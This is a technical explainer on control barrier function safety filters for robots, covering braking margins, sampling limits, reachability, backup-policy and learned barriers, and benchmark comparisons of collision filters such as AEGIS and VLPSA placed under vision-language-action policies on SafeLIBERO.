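A robot usually has more than one obstacle to avoid. The direct method is to give each obstacle its own function h and its own constraint in the quadratic program. Each constraint rules out some commands, and the program picks the remaining command closest to the nominal action. The formula for a single constraint no longer applies in general, but the program is still small enough to solve very quickly. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a robot arm satisfied 168 constraints at once while an operator deliberately drove it towards violations. The controller ran more than 1,000 times a second. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) evaluates one function of position at many points along a seven-jointed arm to protect the whole arm.

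Conditions that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a robot stands between two people, each 0.3 metres away and walking towards it at 0.5 metres a second, with the same minimum gap and α as before. The condition for the person on the left requires the robot to move right at 0.1 metres a second or more, while the condition for the person on the right requires it to move left at least that fast. No command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

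Molnar and Ames give a general test for such conflicts, which in this example amounts to adding the two conditions together. The robot's velocity cancels, since any step away from one person is a step towards the other. The two gaps together therefore shrink at 1 metre a second whatever the robot does, but the conditions allow only 0.8. If the obstacles are stationary and the robot takes velocity commands, this problem cannot arise inside the safe set, because standing still satisfies every condition. Limits on the motors can create further conflicts, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*.

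### "And" and "or"

The robot must satisfy every condition listed in the program, such as avoiding the carton, the shelf and the person. Some constraints, however, require only one of several conditions to hold. To stay clear of a rectangular box, for example, a robot must be to the left of it, to the right, above or below. Listing all four conditions would require the robot to be on every side of the box at once.

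Designers can instead combine the functions into one. The smaller of two numbers is zero or more only when both are, and the larger is zero or more when at least one is. So "and" becomes a minimum and "or" becomes a maximum, while a minus sign in front of h gives "not". For the box, h is the largest of four distances, one for each side. These operations also nest. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) expresses the rule "at least two of these three conditions must hold" as

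max( min(h₁, h₂), min(h₂, h₃), min(h₁, h₃) )

The drawback is that minima and maxima have corners. When the largest of the four distances changes from "left" to "above", the gradient changes direction at once, and the filtered command can jump with it. Molnar and Ames therefore replace the maximum of N functions with a smooth approximation:

h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + … + e^(κh_N))

This approximation is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (ln N)/κ, so a larger κ gives a closer fit and a sharper corner. An overestimate is dangerous because it counts some states just inside the box as safe. Subtracting (ln N)/κ prevents this but treats some free space as unsafe. The matching formula for a minimum never exceeds the true value, so it needs no such correction. The designer still has to check that the combined function is a control barrier function, since combining valid ones does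 not guarantee it.

In Molnar and Ames's simulation with κ set to 2, a rectangular robot moved smoothly around a rectangular obstacle to its goal. As they increased κ towards infinity, the sharp corner returned and the commanded velocity jumped, which real motors may be unable to follow. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead handles nested minima and maxima without smoothing them.

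### How this differs from a potential field

Khatib's artificial potential field method (1986) also keeps robots away from obstacles. The goal attracts the robot, each obstacle repels it more strongly as it comes closer, and the robot moves according to the sum of these forces. The repulsion applies everywhere within a chosen radius of the obstacle, even when the robot is already moving away. A barrier-function filter doesn't change a retreating robot's nominal action, because that action already satisfies the barrier condition.

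Singletary and colleagues compared a potential field with a barrier-function filter on a simulated robot that had to pass two obstacles. With the potential field, the robot reached its goal when the radius of influence was 1 or 0.25 metres, but got stuck at 0.5 metres and oscillated at 0.1. With the filter, it reached the goal without oscillating at every α they tried. They then flew a real quadrotor through a doorway 0.7 metres wide. It got through with the filter but not with the potential field. Ames, who helped invent control barrier functions, co-wrote the paper, so the comparison isn't neutral. However, the team tuned the potential field for the quadrotor in simulation and left the filter's α at 1.

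They also proved that the two methods are closely related. For a robot controlled by velocity, any repulsive potential U that meets their definition can be turned into a control barrier function, h = 1/(1 + U) − δ, where δ is a small positive constant. The attractive potential then supplies the nominal action. *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields* (2024) reaches a similar result for the older kind of barrier function, which becomes infinite at the boundary.

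Barrier functions share the best-known weakness of potential fields, which is that the robot can get stuck. If the policy in the disc example commands (0.5, 0), straight at the centre, the correction points straight back, and the robot slows almost to a standstill in front of the disc without turning aside. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that a filter can even create resting points that attract the robot from nearby positions.

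## When does the guarantee hold on a real robot?

A function h is a valid barrier only if the robot can always carry out some command that satisfies the barrier condition. The distance to an obstacle qualifies if the robot can change its velocity instantly, but real robots need room to brake.

### Distance and braking

In the example of the robot approaching a stationary person at 0.5 metres a second, let h = d − 0.1. With α at 10, the filter first acts when h is 0.05 metres and then requires braking of 5 metres per second squared. If the robot can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.0625 metres to stop and overshoots the edge of the safe set by 1.25 centimetres. The person is unhurt because the minimum gap was 10 centimetres. With a minimum gap of zero, the robot would have hit them at about 0.22 metres a second.

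The repair is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.1 − v²/(2a)

Here a is the deceleration the brakes can reliably deliver, 2 metres per second squared. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the safe set, which makes this h valid. With α still at 10, the filter starts to slow the robot 11.25 centimetres before the minimum gap, and the braking it commands rises gradually from zero to at most 2 metres per second squared.

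A smaller α would also work, but only up to a certain speed. The plain distance function requires braking of up to αv, so α can be at most 4 for a robot approaching at 0.5 metres a second and at most 2 for one approaching at 1 metre a second. With α at 2, the filter would start to slow even the slower robot 25 centimetres before it reached the minimum gap.

Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety on the Fly* that the distance from failure may itself be a valid barrier if nothing limits the commands. It is not a valid barrier for a pendulum with a weak motor that Wabersich and colleagues use to compare filters. The pendulum weighs 2 kilograms, stands upright on a one-metre rod, and may tilt by up to 0.3 radians. Its motor can supply only 3 newton-metres, which balances gravity up to a tilt of about 0.15 radians. If the pendulum comes to rest at 0.2 radians, it is still within the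 permitted range, but the motor is too weak to stop it from falling past 0.3.

### Commands that act through acceleration

Many robots accept forces or accelerations instead of velocities. For these robots, an h that contains only a distance gives the quadratic program nothing to adjust, as with the car's cruise control. *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes using such an h as a common design mistake.

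A high-order barrier function deals with it by applying the barrier condition twice. The designer defines a second function from the first:

h₂ = dh/dt + α₁h

For the robot and the person, h₂ = α₁(d − 0.1) − v. Its rate of change contains the acceleration, so the filter can enforce dh₂/dt ≥ −α₂h₂. If h and h₂ both start at or above zero, this constraint keeps h₂ at or above zero. That means dh/dt ≥ −α₁h, so h stays at or above zero too. If the command appears only after three or four derivatives, the designer defines further functions in the same way.

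This brings the command into the condition but does not increase how hard the robot can brake. At the edge where h₂ is zero, the robot has to brake at α₁v to stay inside. With α₁ at 10 and a speed of 0.5 metres a second, the required deceleration is 5 metres per second squared, the same as before. A high-order barrier is valid only if the motors can deliver the braking it requires, so the designer has to check that too.

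### Programs with no solution

Once the designer writes the motor limits into the quadratic program, it can no longer return an impossible command, but it may return none at all because no command meets every constraint. In the first braking example, the barrier would require a deceleration of 5 when the limit is 2. Zhao and colleagues trace such failures to weak motors, barrier functions that ignore how the robot moves, and badly chosen parameters. Barriers that each work alone can also conflict, as they did for the robot caught between two approaching people.

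One remedy is to relax the condition to dh/dt ≥ −αh − s, where s is zero or more and the program heavily penalizes larger values of s. If the motors are the only other limit, the program always has a solution. But the proof no longer applies while s is above zero, so the robot may violate the safety limit. The early barrier-function papers used the same method more safely. As Zhao and colleagues explain, those papers relaxed the requirement that the robot make progress towards its goal and kept the safety condition strict.

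It is better to construct the barriers so that one known command always satisfies all of them. Subtracting the full stopping distance at the robot's current speed in each h does this for any number of stationary obstacles, provided that the robot can brake directly against its motion. Full braking then never lowers any h, because no gap can shrink faster than the robot moves. This is cautious when the robot drives alongside a shelf rather than towards it. It also does not resolve conflicts between the barriers for moving people, so the layer still needs a fallback for when the solver finds no solution, such as braking as hard as possible.

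### Time between checks

A real filter calculates a command, holds it for one control period, and calculates again. Suppose the robot can change speed instantly, α is 10, and the filter runs five times a second. When h is 5 centimetres, the filter permits 50 centimetres a second. At that speed, the robot travels 10 centimetres before the next check and ends 5 centimetres outside the safe set.

If the filter lets h fall at a rate αh for a period Δt, h falls to h(1 − αΔt) by the next check. This is positive only if α is less than 1/Δt, the condition Hsu and colleagues give for the guarantee to hold when the filter runs at intervals. A filter that runs 100 times a second can use any α below 100 per second. If it ran only when a VLA completed a pass, every 400 milliseconds, α would have to be below 2.5 per second.

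The calculation treats dh/dt as constant during each period, which is only approximately true for a robot that turns or accelerates. Hsu and colleagues neglect this error in their proof and note that practical filters usually enforce a stricter condition on dh/dt to compensate for it. Running the filter at a high rate keeps the error small, so sampling is one of the easier problems to fix.

### Servos that lag behind

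A filter on velocity commands also relies on the servos to follow them. Suppose a servo closes about 63% of the gap between its actual and commanded speed every 0.05 seconds. With α at 10 and an approach speed of 0.5 metres a second, the robot always moves slightly faster than the filter commands and overshoots the edge by about 3 millimetres. A servo of this kind does not overshoot if α is at most 1/(4τ), where τ is the 0.05-second lag, so the limit here is 5. A lag like this can explain why the simulated robot that Singletary and colleagues tested failed to stay clear of its obstacles only at the largest α.

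Designers need a bound on the tracking error to know how far to shrink the safe set. Hsu and colleagues describe FaSTrack, a method that computes this bound in advance. It treats the problem as a pursuit game in which a detailed model of the robot chases the simple model used for planning, and it finds the furthest apart the two can get. Designers then enlarge every obstacle by that distance. The bound depends on the accuracy of the detailed model, so a heavier load or a worn gearbox can invalidate it.

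### Errors in the model

The filter computes dh/dt from f and g, so an error in either makes the result wrong. Suppose h can fall 0.05 metres a second faster than the model predicts. Including this error in the barrier condition shows that h can fall to −0.05/α but no lower, so the robot may come 2.5 centimetres too close with α at 2, or half a centimetre with α at 10. This type of result, known as input-to-state safety, is useful because it shows that a small model error causes only a small violation and gives a limit on its size.

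A larger α therefore protects better against model error, but a smaller α is better when braking is limited, sampling is slow or the servos lag, so designers cannot fix all four problems by tuning α.

A robust barrier function prevents the violation by adding the worst-case error to the condition. In the example, the robot then stops up to 2.5 centimetres early. This margin grows with the assumed error, and Zhao and colleagues report that loose bounds often make robots overly cautious. A disturbance observer reduces the margin by comparing predicted and actual motion to estimate the error as the robot runs. The margin then has to cover only the error in that estimate. Other methods learn the error from data, but their guarantees usually hold only with a stated probability.

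### Getting stuck

A robot that stalls in front of an obstacle has not broken the guarantee, since h stays positive, but it fails at its task.

How long the robot stays stuck depends on the obstacle's shape and on the policy. Suppose the policy always heads for a goal directly behind the obstacle. If the obstacle is a disc and the robot is nudged slightly to one side, the filtered command carries it further round that side, so ordinary sensor noise eventually frees it. If the obstacle is a long flat wall, the filtered command carries the robot back to the point nearest the goal after every nudge.

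The filter behaves this way because it makes the smallest correction at each instant, even when a larger one now would prevent many later. Wabersich and colleagues computed what an ideal filter would do with their pendulum if it were given all the future torque commands. It overrode the commands for 1.8 seconds and then let the rest through. The practical filters kept intervening for most of the six seconds in which the commands pushed the pendulum towards its limits.

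Designers can have a planner supply a route around the obstacle, or add a small sideways command once the robot has stood still for a few seconds. Neither endangers anyone, because the new command still passes through the filter. A robot that remains stuck can call for help. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves for future work the unwanted resting points that a filter may create.

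### Computing the largest safe set

The stopping-distance formula works because braking in a straight line is simple. Nobody can write down such a formula for an arm whose joints pull on one another, so designers have to compute a barrier or do without one.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It divides the range of possible states into a grid and gives each point x a value V(x), which starts as the distance from failure, g(x). It then updates every point repeatedly:

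V(x) ← min( g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) )

Here u is the robot's command and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, for which the calculation uses the worst case. Once the values stop changing, V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will have from state x onward if it acts as well as it can. The states where V is at least zero form the largest safe set, and where V is smooth it is a valid control barrier function.

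For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 angles by 201 speeds, about 20,000 points, and the calculation took roughly a minute on a laptop. The resulting safe set contained the one from their hand-designed barrier function, an ellipse that reached a tilt of only about 0.16 radians. But at 100 values per variable, each extra state variable multiplies the number of points by 100. A system with six variables needs a trillion points, and a seven-joint arm, which has fourteen, needs 10²⁸. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but someone then has to check the approximation.

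The designers also compute V for robot dynamics set in advance, so they have to compute it again if an arm picks up a heavier tool than they allowed for.

### Simulating a backup policy

Evaluating one backup policy, such as braking to a halt, takes less computation than searching for the best way to stay safe. The designer picks the policy, and in each cycle the layer simulates it from the present state and sets h to the smallest margin along the way. For straight-line braking, this gives d − 0.1 − v²/(2a), so the formula from the start of this section is the simplest case of a backup-policy barrier.

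In Simplex, the monitor would switch to the backup when this margin reached zero. Here the filter also computes how h changes with the state and uses this in a CBF-QP, so it can correct the policy's command gradually. The backup command always satisfies the CBF condition, so the QP has a solution. The standard version requires the simulation to end in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still away from obstacles. A poor backup policy makes the robot more cautious but not unsafe.

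Knoedler and colleagues replace the requirement for a known final set with a long enough simulation. They prove that h is valid if the most dangerous moment always comes before the simulation ends. On a simulated Segway, a 5-second simulation was too short, and the filter let the machine break its constraints. A 10-second simulation gave nearly the same safe set as a 30-second one.

The filter can also correct a command wrongly because the simulation records the robot's position only at intervals. Suppose a robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared from 0.7 metres per second, and the simulation records its position every half second. The robot stops after 0.7 seconds, but its furthest recorded position is at 0.5 seconds. The program therefore underestimates the effect of extra speed on the stopping point by nearly 30%, which makes the filter's correction wrong. Fitting a smooth curve through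 the recorded positions removes the error in this example.

The full method, the Robust Policy CBF, handles model error by repeating the simulation with many random disturbances, including extreme ones, and keeping the worst result. The team tested it on a small Crazyflie quadcopter flying six random paths past an obstacle. They modelled the quadcopter crudely, as a point that accelerates on command, and treated everything else as a disturbance. A laptop simulated 64 five-second disturbance sequences 100 times a second. With α at 5, the quadcopter always collided when the filter didn't account for model error, and never collided with the robust filter. The simpler filter was also safe when α was small enough, but the team could not have known the right value beforehand.

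The team built the barriers into a sampling-based driving controller for a simulated AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale racing car. A collision here means touching the edge of the track, and a crash means stopping after hitting it.

| Controller | Collisions per lap | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 4.53 | 0.80 |
| High-order barrier that ignores motor limits | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Policy barrier without disturbances | 1.23 | 0.12 |
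| Robust Policy CBF | 1.13 | 0.09 |

Most of the improvement came from having any barrier, even one that was not strictly valid. The best version still touched the edge more than once a lap. The proof covers an idealised barrier, but the running program uses a finite simulation and a finite sample of disturbances. Knoedler and colleagues state that the program ensures robustness only to the disturbances it has sampled.

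### Planning in every cycle

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan instead of simulating a fixed policy. In each cycle, it looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the nominal action, respects every constraint, and brings the robot to a set of states where it can stay safe indefinitely. The robot carries out the first command, and the filter plans again. If the filter finds no plan, the robot continues with the last valid one, much as in black-box Simplex. To allow for model error, designers can enlarge the obstacles and shrink the final set so that the robot is safe anywhere within a tube around the plan.

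On the pendulum, a filter that planned 20 steps of 0.05 seconds ahead had the largest safe set of the practical methods and changed the commands least. With only two steps, the filter changed the commands more than any of the others. The longer plans also needed several orders of magnitude more computation. The search is often nonconvex, so a solver can return a poor plan or miss a good one, and according to Knoedler and colleagues, computation typically grows with the cube of the planning horizon.

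Leaving out the safe final set makes the search easier but weakens the guarantee. Knoedler and colleagues tested a filter without that set on their Segway, using a model that ignored changes in the robot's mass, and it broke the constraints in every case. This filter lacked both of the features that protect the full method, so the result doesn't count against predictive filters in general.

### Learning the barrier

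Engineers can also train a neural network to act as h. This is appealing because designing a barrier by hand takes expert knowledge, and for many robots nobody knows how large the safe set could be (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*). A network can learn from examples of safe and unsafe states, or from recordings of an expert who keeps the robot safe.

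A valid barrier must satisfy its condition at every state in the safe set, but training checks only some of them. Zhao and colleagues warn that a learned barrier may fit its training data and still fail the condition on dh/dt. Knoedler and colleagues add that naive training can produce a tiny or even empty safe set. Someone therefore has to verify the network before the guarantee holds.

Verifying a barrier network is easier than verifying a VLA, because it may have only a few thousand weights and usually receives positions and speeds instead of camera images. Hsu and colleagues describe how to avoid verifying any network by learning the backup policy instead of the barrier. The safety layer simulates the learned backup policy, allowing for the worst disturbance, and relies on it only if the whole simulation is safe. A badly trained backup then makes the robot stop more often but doesn't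 make it collide.

A state-action barrier function addresses a different problem with learned barriers. A filter that runs in discrete steps has to predict the next state for each possible command and evaluate h there. If h is a neural network, the resulting optimization problem is generally nonconvex and slow to solve. He et al. instead train a function Q(x, u) of the state x and command u, where Q ≤ 0 means the next state is safe. They restrict Q to a simple quadratic form in u, so the problem is convex and quick to solve.

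The guarantee also tolerates a learning error of up to half of λ, a spare margin built into the exact Q. Every safe state has some command that the exact Q scores at −λ or lower. If the network's error is never more than Δ, the network scores that command at −λ + Δ or lower. The filter accepts any command the network scores that low, so it always finds one. The true score of an accepted command is at most −λ + 2Δ, which is zero or less if Δ is no more than half of λ, so the robot is always safe.

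The argument depends on knowing Δ for every state and command, which brings back part of the verification problem. Restricting Q to a quadratic form also tends to increase the error. He and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum between elastic walls, with 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. With the spare margin included, almost all trajectories stayed inside the set. The largest loss of task performance was about 34%, in a version without the quadratic restriction. The pendulum has only two state variables and one motor, yet training used about 40,000 samples computed from a known model, so the result is weak evidence for how the method would perform on a seven-joint arm.

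### What each method needs

| Method | What it assumes | What it computes in each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance minus stopping distance | The brakes always deliver at least the assumed deceleration | A small quadratic program |
| High-order barrier | The motors can deliver every acceleration it demands | A small quadratic program |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model with few state variables and bounded disturbances | A look-up in a stored grid, then a switch or a small quadratic program |
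| Backup-policy barrier | An accurate model, a backup policy and a small set known to be safe | One simulation, its gradient and a small quadratic program |
| Robust Policy CBF | A long enough simulation, and samples that include the worst disturbances | Many simulations (64 on the quadcopter), a gradient and a small quadratic program |
| Predictive safety filter | A model with bounded error and a safe set in which every plan can end | A full plan, often through a nonconvex search |
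| State-action barrier | A model for training and a proven limit on the learning error | A pass through small networks and a convex program |
| Neural barrier | Proof that the network meets the barrier condition throughout its safe set | A pass through the network, its gradient and a program that may be nonconvex in discrete time |

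## What happens when the filter runs under a vision-language-action model?

To apply a barrier function, a filter needs the positions and shapes of the obstacles, as well as information about which objects the robot is supposed to touch. In the examples so far, the filter had both. A VLA provides neither, since it outputs only movements. A filter that treated everything in view as an obstacle would keep the gripper away from the bowl it has to pick up. The filters that researchers have built for VLAs since late 2025 mostly solve the same small quadratic program as before. They differ in how they identify what to avoid and in how much of the robot they protect.

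### One obstacle and one gripper

AEGIS, the system from the opening section, guards against only one object. Hu and colleagues prompt a vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle for the task, preferably from a fixed list, and the filter does not account for anything else on the table, including the bowl. Before fitting an ellipsoid around the obstacle's 3D point cloud, the software drops points outside the workspace, then the 20% farthest from the cloud's centre, then everything outside the largest remaining cluster.

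No simple formula gives the distance between two ellipsoids, so AEGIS places a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, facing the obstacle, and measures from there. If the plane faces in direction n, the barrier function is

h = n·(c_o − c_g) − r_g − r_o

Here c_o and c_g are the centres of the obstacle and the gripper, and r_o and r_g are how far each ellipsoid extends from its centre along n. If the centres are 30 centimetres apart along n, and the gripper extends 12 centimetres and the carton 8, then h is 10 centimetres. Whenever h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids and they cannot touch. A badly tilted plane makes h smaller than the true distance, so the program also turns the plane a little in each cycle to keep the two close.

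In simulation, the filter ran 20 times a second with α set to 10, which satisfies the sampling condition from the previous section. At this setting, a gripper heading straight for the carton at 20 centimetres a second keeps its full speed until h is 2 centimetres. If the ellipsoid were 2 centimetres too small, the gripper would reach the carton just as the filter began to slow it.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle, provided that the vision-language model has named the right object, the two ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle, and the plane separates the ellipsoids at the start. The enclosure assumption may not hold, because the pipeline discards a fifth of the points. The theorem does not cover the forearm or any other object on the table.

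### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and called the result SafeLIBERO. Four tasks come from each of four suites. The Spatial suite varies the layout of the objects, Object varies the thing to pick up, Goal varies the outcome the robot must achieve, and Long chains several steps together. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object (Level I) and one with an obstacle across the robot's path (Level II), which makes 32 scenarios. Each scenario has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision does not end an episode, so a robot can hit an obstacle and still get credit for finishing the task.

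The policy was a version of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO. Without a filter, it avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and completed 57.8% of tasks. With AEGIS, collision avoidance rose to 68.9% and task success to 67.5%.

The filter can help the policy finish more tasks even though it only ever restricts it. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the target or gets in the way. In the Long suite, however, task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, so in longer tasks the filter seems to have hindered the policy more than it helped.

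About 31% of episodes still contained a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these to perception errors, in which the vision-language model picked the wrong object, the object detector gave the wrong location, or the point filtering left the ellipsoid too small. The filter also constrained only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things. They also tested AEGIS on a real Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but the paper shows this on video and gives no counts.

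### Turning a map into a barrier

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, do away with the search for one critical obstacle. Their software combines depth measurements into an occupancy map, a 3D grid whose cells are either occupied or free, and derives a single barrier function from the whole map. It does this by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

throughout the free space, with h equal to zero on every obstacle surface and f a negative function that the designer chooses. The same equation describes the steady temperature in a room whose walls stay at zero degrees while a heater warms all the air evenly. The air is warmest far from the walls and cools smoothly towards them, and h behaves in the same way. It is positive in free space and zero at the surfaces, as a barrier function has to be.

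In one dimension, the equation can be solved by hand. For a gap one metre wide between two shelves, with f set to −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance in metres from the left shelf. The value of h is 0.09 ten centimetres from either shelf and 0.25 in the middle. Its slope always points away from the nearer shelf. This h is smooth, whereas the ordinary distance to the nearest shelf has a corner in the middle, where its slope abruptly changes direction. It therefore avoids the jumps that minima and maxima can cause in a filtered command, however many objects are on the table. However, the equation must be solved again every time the map changes.

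### The whole arm and whatever it holds

The barrier function h gives a value at every point in space, so Wilkinson and colleagues can apply it to any part of the robot. They cover the arm's surface with sample points and write one barrier condition for each. The command is a set of seven joint velocities, and the arm's geometry determines how fast each sample point moves in response. Each condition is therefore linear in the command, as the quadratic program requires. Another term accounts for changes in h when the obstacles move.

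Sample points alone would leave the surface between them unprotected, so the software enlarges every obstacle before solving the equation. If every point on the surface is within 2 centimetres of a sample, the enlargement is 2 centimetres. As long as all the samples stay outside the enlarged obstacles, no part of the surface can reach the real ones.

The method extends easily to an object in the gripper. When the robot grasps a banana, the software encloses it in a volume that moves with the hand, places sample points on that volume, and adds them to the list. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the banana then stays clear of obstacles too, assuming that it doesn't shift in the gripper and starts clear of them. The second assumption is false when the robot grasps the banana, because it is still lying on the table. The barrier condition then requires the robot to move the banana away from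 the surface, as it would for any robot that starts slightly outside its safe set.

Solving the equation on a fine grid is slow. For a cubic workspace 2.4 metres on each side, a grid of 1-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds per update on a desktop graphics card, during which a hand moving at 1.6 metres a second travels 42 centimetres. A grid of 3-centimetre cells took 6.5 milliseconds, but narrow gaps between objects can disappear at that resolution. Wilkinson and colleagues use the coarse grid for the whole workspace and add a fine one only where the robot is working. Together the two grids took 8.5 milliseconds.

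The software combines the two solutions by taking the larger value, the "or" operation from the earlier section. This is safe because each solution is positive only where its own map shows free space, and the coarse map marks a cell as occupied if any fine cell inside it is occupied. Near the edge of the fine region, the fine solution drops to zero even in empty air because the software has to impose some value there, so the combined value comes from the coarse solution. The quadratic program has one condition per grid at each sample point, and it loosens the condition for the smaller value by the difference between the two values.

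### What the second benchmark run found

Wilkinson and colleagues ran π0.5 on SafeLIBERO again, without a filter, with AEGIS (which they call VLSA*) and with their own filter, VLPSA. The robot avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes without a filter, 73.0% with AEGIS and 91.2% with VLPSA, so about two-thirds fewer episodes had a collision with VLPSA than with AEGIS. But the robot completed the task without a collision in 18.3%, 54.4% and 52.1% of episodes respectively, and the difference between the two filters on this measure is not statistically significant.

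These figures can't be set directly beside the ones from Hu and colleagues, because the later study changed the test in four ways:

- Wilkinson and colleagues took the obstacle's identity from the simulator instead of a vision-language model, which removes one of the errors that Hu and colleagues blamed.
- All the controllers ran at 100 steps a second instead of 20.
- They slightly altered the conditions for counting a task as finished.
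- They checked every contact in the simulation and counted it only if the visible shapes of the objects overlapped, or if the obstacle moved without a recorded contact.

In the last change, Wilkinson and colleagues reject collisions that the simulator, MuJoCo, records across a visible gap. Such false contacts can occur because MuJoCo calculates contacts with simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible object. The check kept 89% of the unfiltered policy's collisions but only 41% of VLPSA's, so the new rule favours their own filter. However, they report that every statistically clear difference in their results remained under the original rule, which counts any displacement of the obstacle by more than a millimetre as a collision.

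In an ablation test, removing the sample points on the held object lowered collision avoidance from 91.2% to 76.7% and collision-free success from 52.1% to 38.0%. Without those points, the filter still protects the whole arm but is hardly better than AEGIS at avoiding collisions.

Results varied widely across the four suites. In the Long suite, VLPSA finished 50.2% of episodes without a collision, against 26.0% for AEGIS. In the Goal suite, AEGIS did better, with 76.8% against 53.2%. VLPSA did worst in the Object suite, where it avoided collisions in 94.2% of episodes but task success fell to 39.0%, below the 49.5% of the unfiltered policy. Collision-free success still rose, from 20.8% to 38.2%. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the filter would push the arm off its path, and the policy would then try to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. They also describe failures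 where the arm was already holding something and needed a longer detour than the policy could plan.

The researchers ran the filter on a real Franka arm, beneath a π0.5 policy that they had fine-tuned on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of them with obstacles. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supplied the map. The software solved Poisson's equation 40 times a second and filtered commands 150 times a second. In a cluttered scene, the unfiltered policy picked up the banana but hit several objects on the way, while the filtered policy completed the task without touching any of them. In another trial, the robot finished the task twice in a row while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. Throughout that trial h stayed positive, which shows only that the arm kept clear of everything in the map. The paper presents these trials as demonstrations and gives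 no success rate for the real robot. It also has no simulation results for moving obstacles, because the obstacles in SafeLIBERO stand still.

### More geometry and moving obstacles

Two other filters also extend protection beyond the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the ellipsoids of AEGIS but places five of them along the gripper, wrist and forearm. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) fits a smooth distance function to each moving part of the arm and to each object on the table. When the gripper closes on its target, WBAG starts treating the target as part of the robot. Both studies also tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, so four groups have now published results for AEGIS.

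| Study | Filter | Collision avoidance | Task finished without collision | No collision, but task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | None | 17.1% | not reported | not reported |
| | AEGIS | 68.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 23.1% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| | AEGIS | 73.0% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| | VLPSA | 91.2% | 52.1% | 39.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | None | 16.6% | 15.1% | 1.5% |
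| | AEGIS | 69.3% | 49.8% | 19.5% |
| | Five ellipsoids | 73.0% | 51.7% | 21.3% |
| Zhen and colleagues | None | 21.3% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| | AEGIS | 70.9% | 51.1% | 19.8% |
| | WBAG | 97.4% | 59.4% | 38.0% |

Agarwal and Raghunathan keep the original 1-millimetre rule for the designated obstacle, while Zhen and colleagues count an episode as unsafe if any object not involved in the task moves by more than a centimetre. Despite these different collision rules, AEGIS scores between 69% and 73% every time, which makes its effect on collisions the best-replicated result in this field. Zhen and colleagues, like Wilkinson and colleagues, gave AEGIS the correct obstacle from the simulator, and it did only slightly better than when a vision-language model had to choose. Naming the wrong obstacle is therefore probably a minor cause of the remaining collisions, and the crude geometry a larger one.

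The studies disagree about how much it helps to protect the arm beyond the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that SafeLIBERO mostly tests gripper collisions and barely tests the other links. But in Zhen and colleagues' experiments, 68.4% of episodes were safe when the filter protected only the gripper and the held object, 77.5% when it protected the whole arm but not the held object, and 97.4% with the full filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan found a smaller benefit. With everything else fixed, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper cut collisions from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes.

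These percentages don't show how serious the collisions were. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how far the obstacle moved in each one. The median was about 15 centimetres without a filter and about 3 centimetres in the collisions that remained when the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. A filter that fails to prevent a collision can therefore still make it milder, though even a small push may spill a full glass.

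The theorems also don't fully cover the systems they tested. Zhen and colleagues let the program relax the barrier condition, at a heavy penalty, when no command satisfies it, and their proof does not cover the moment of grasping. When Agarwal and Raghunathan's program has no solution, their software executes the policy's own command, which leaves the robot unprotected when it may need the filter most. They acknowledge this and describe their reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

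An ellipsoid fitted at the start of an episode becomes useless if the obstacle moves away from it. Agarwal and Raghunathan follow the obstacle through the camera images with optical flow, which tracks small patches from one frame to the next, and shift the ellipsoid every five steps. They tested this in six conditions, five of them with a hazard that moved at 5 centimetres a second. Averaged over all six, collisions occurred in 65.6% of episodes without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS, which leaves its ellipsoid where it started, and 27.3% with their filter. They also tested it on a real SO-101, a small low-cost arm, by carrying the hazard across its path by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without. It finished the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without.

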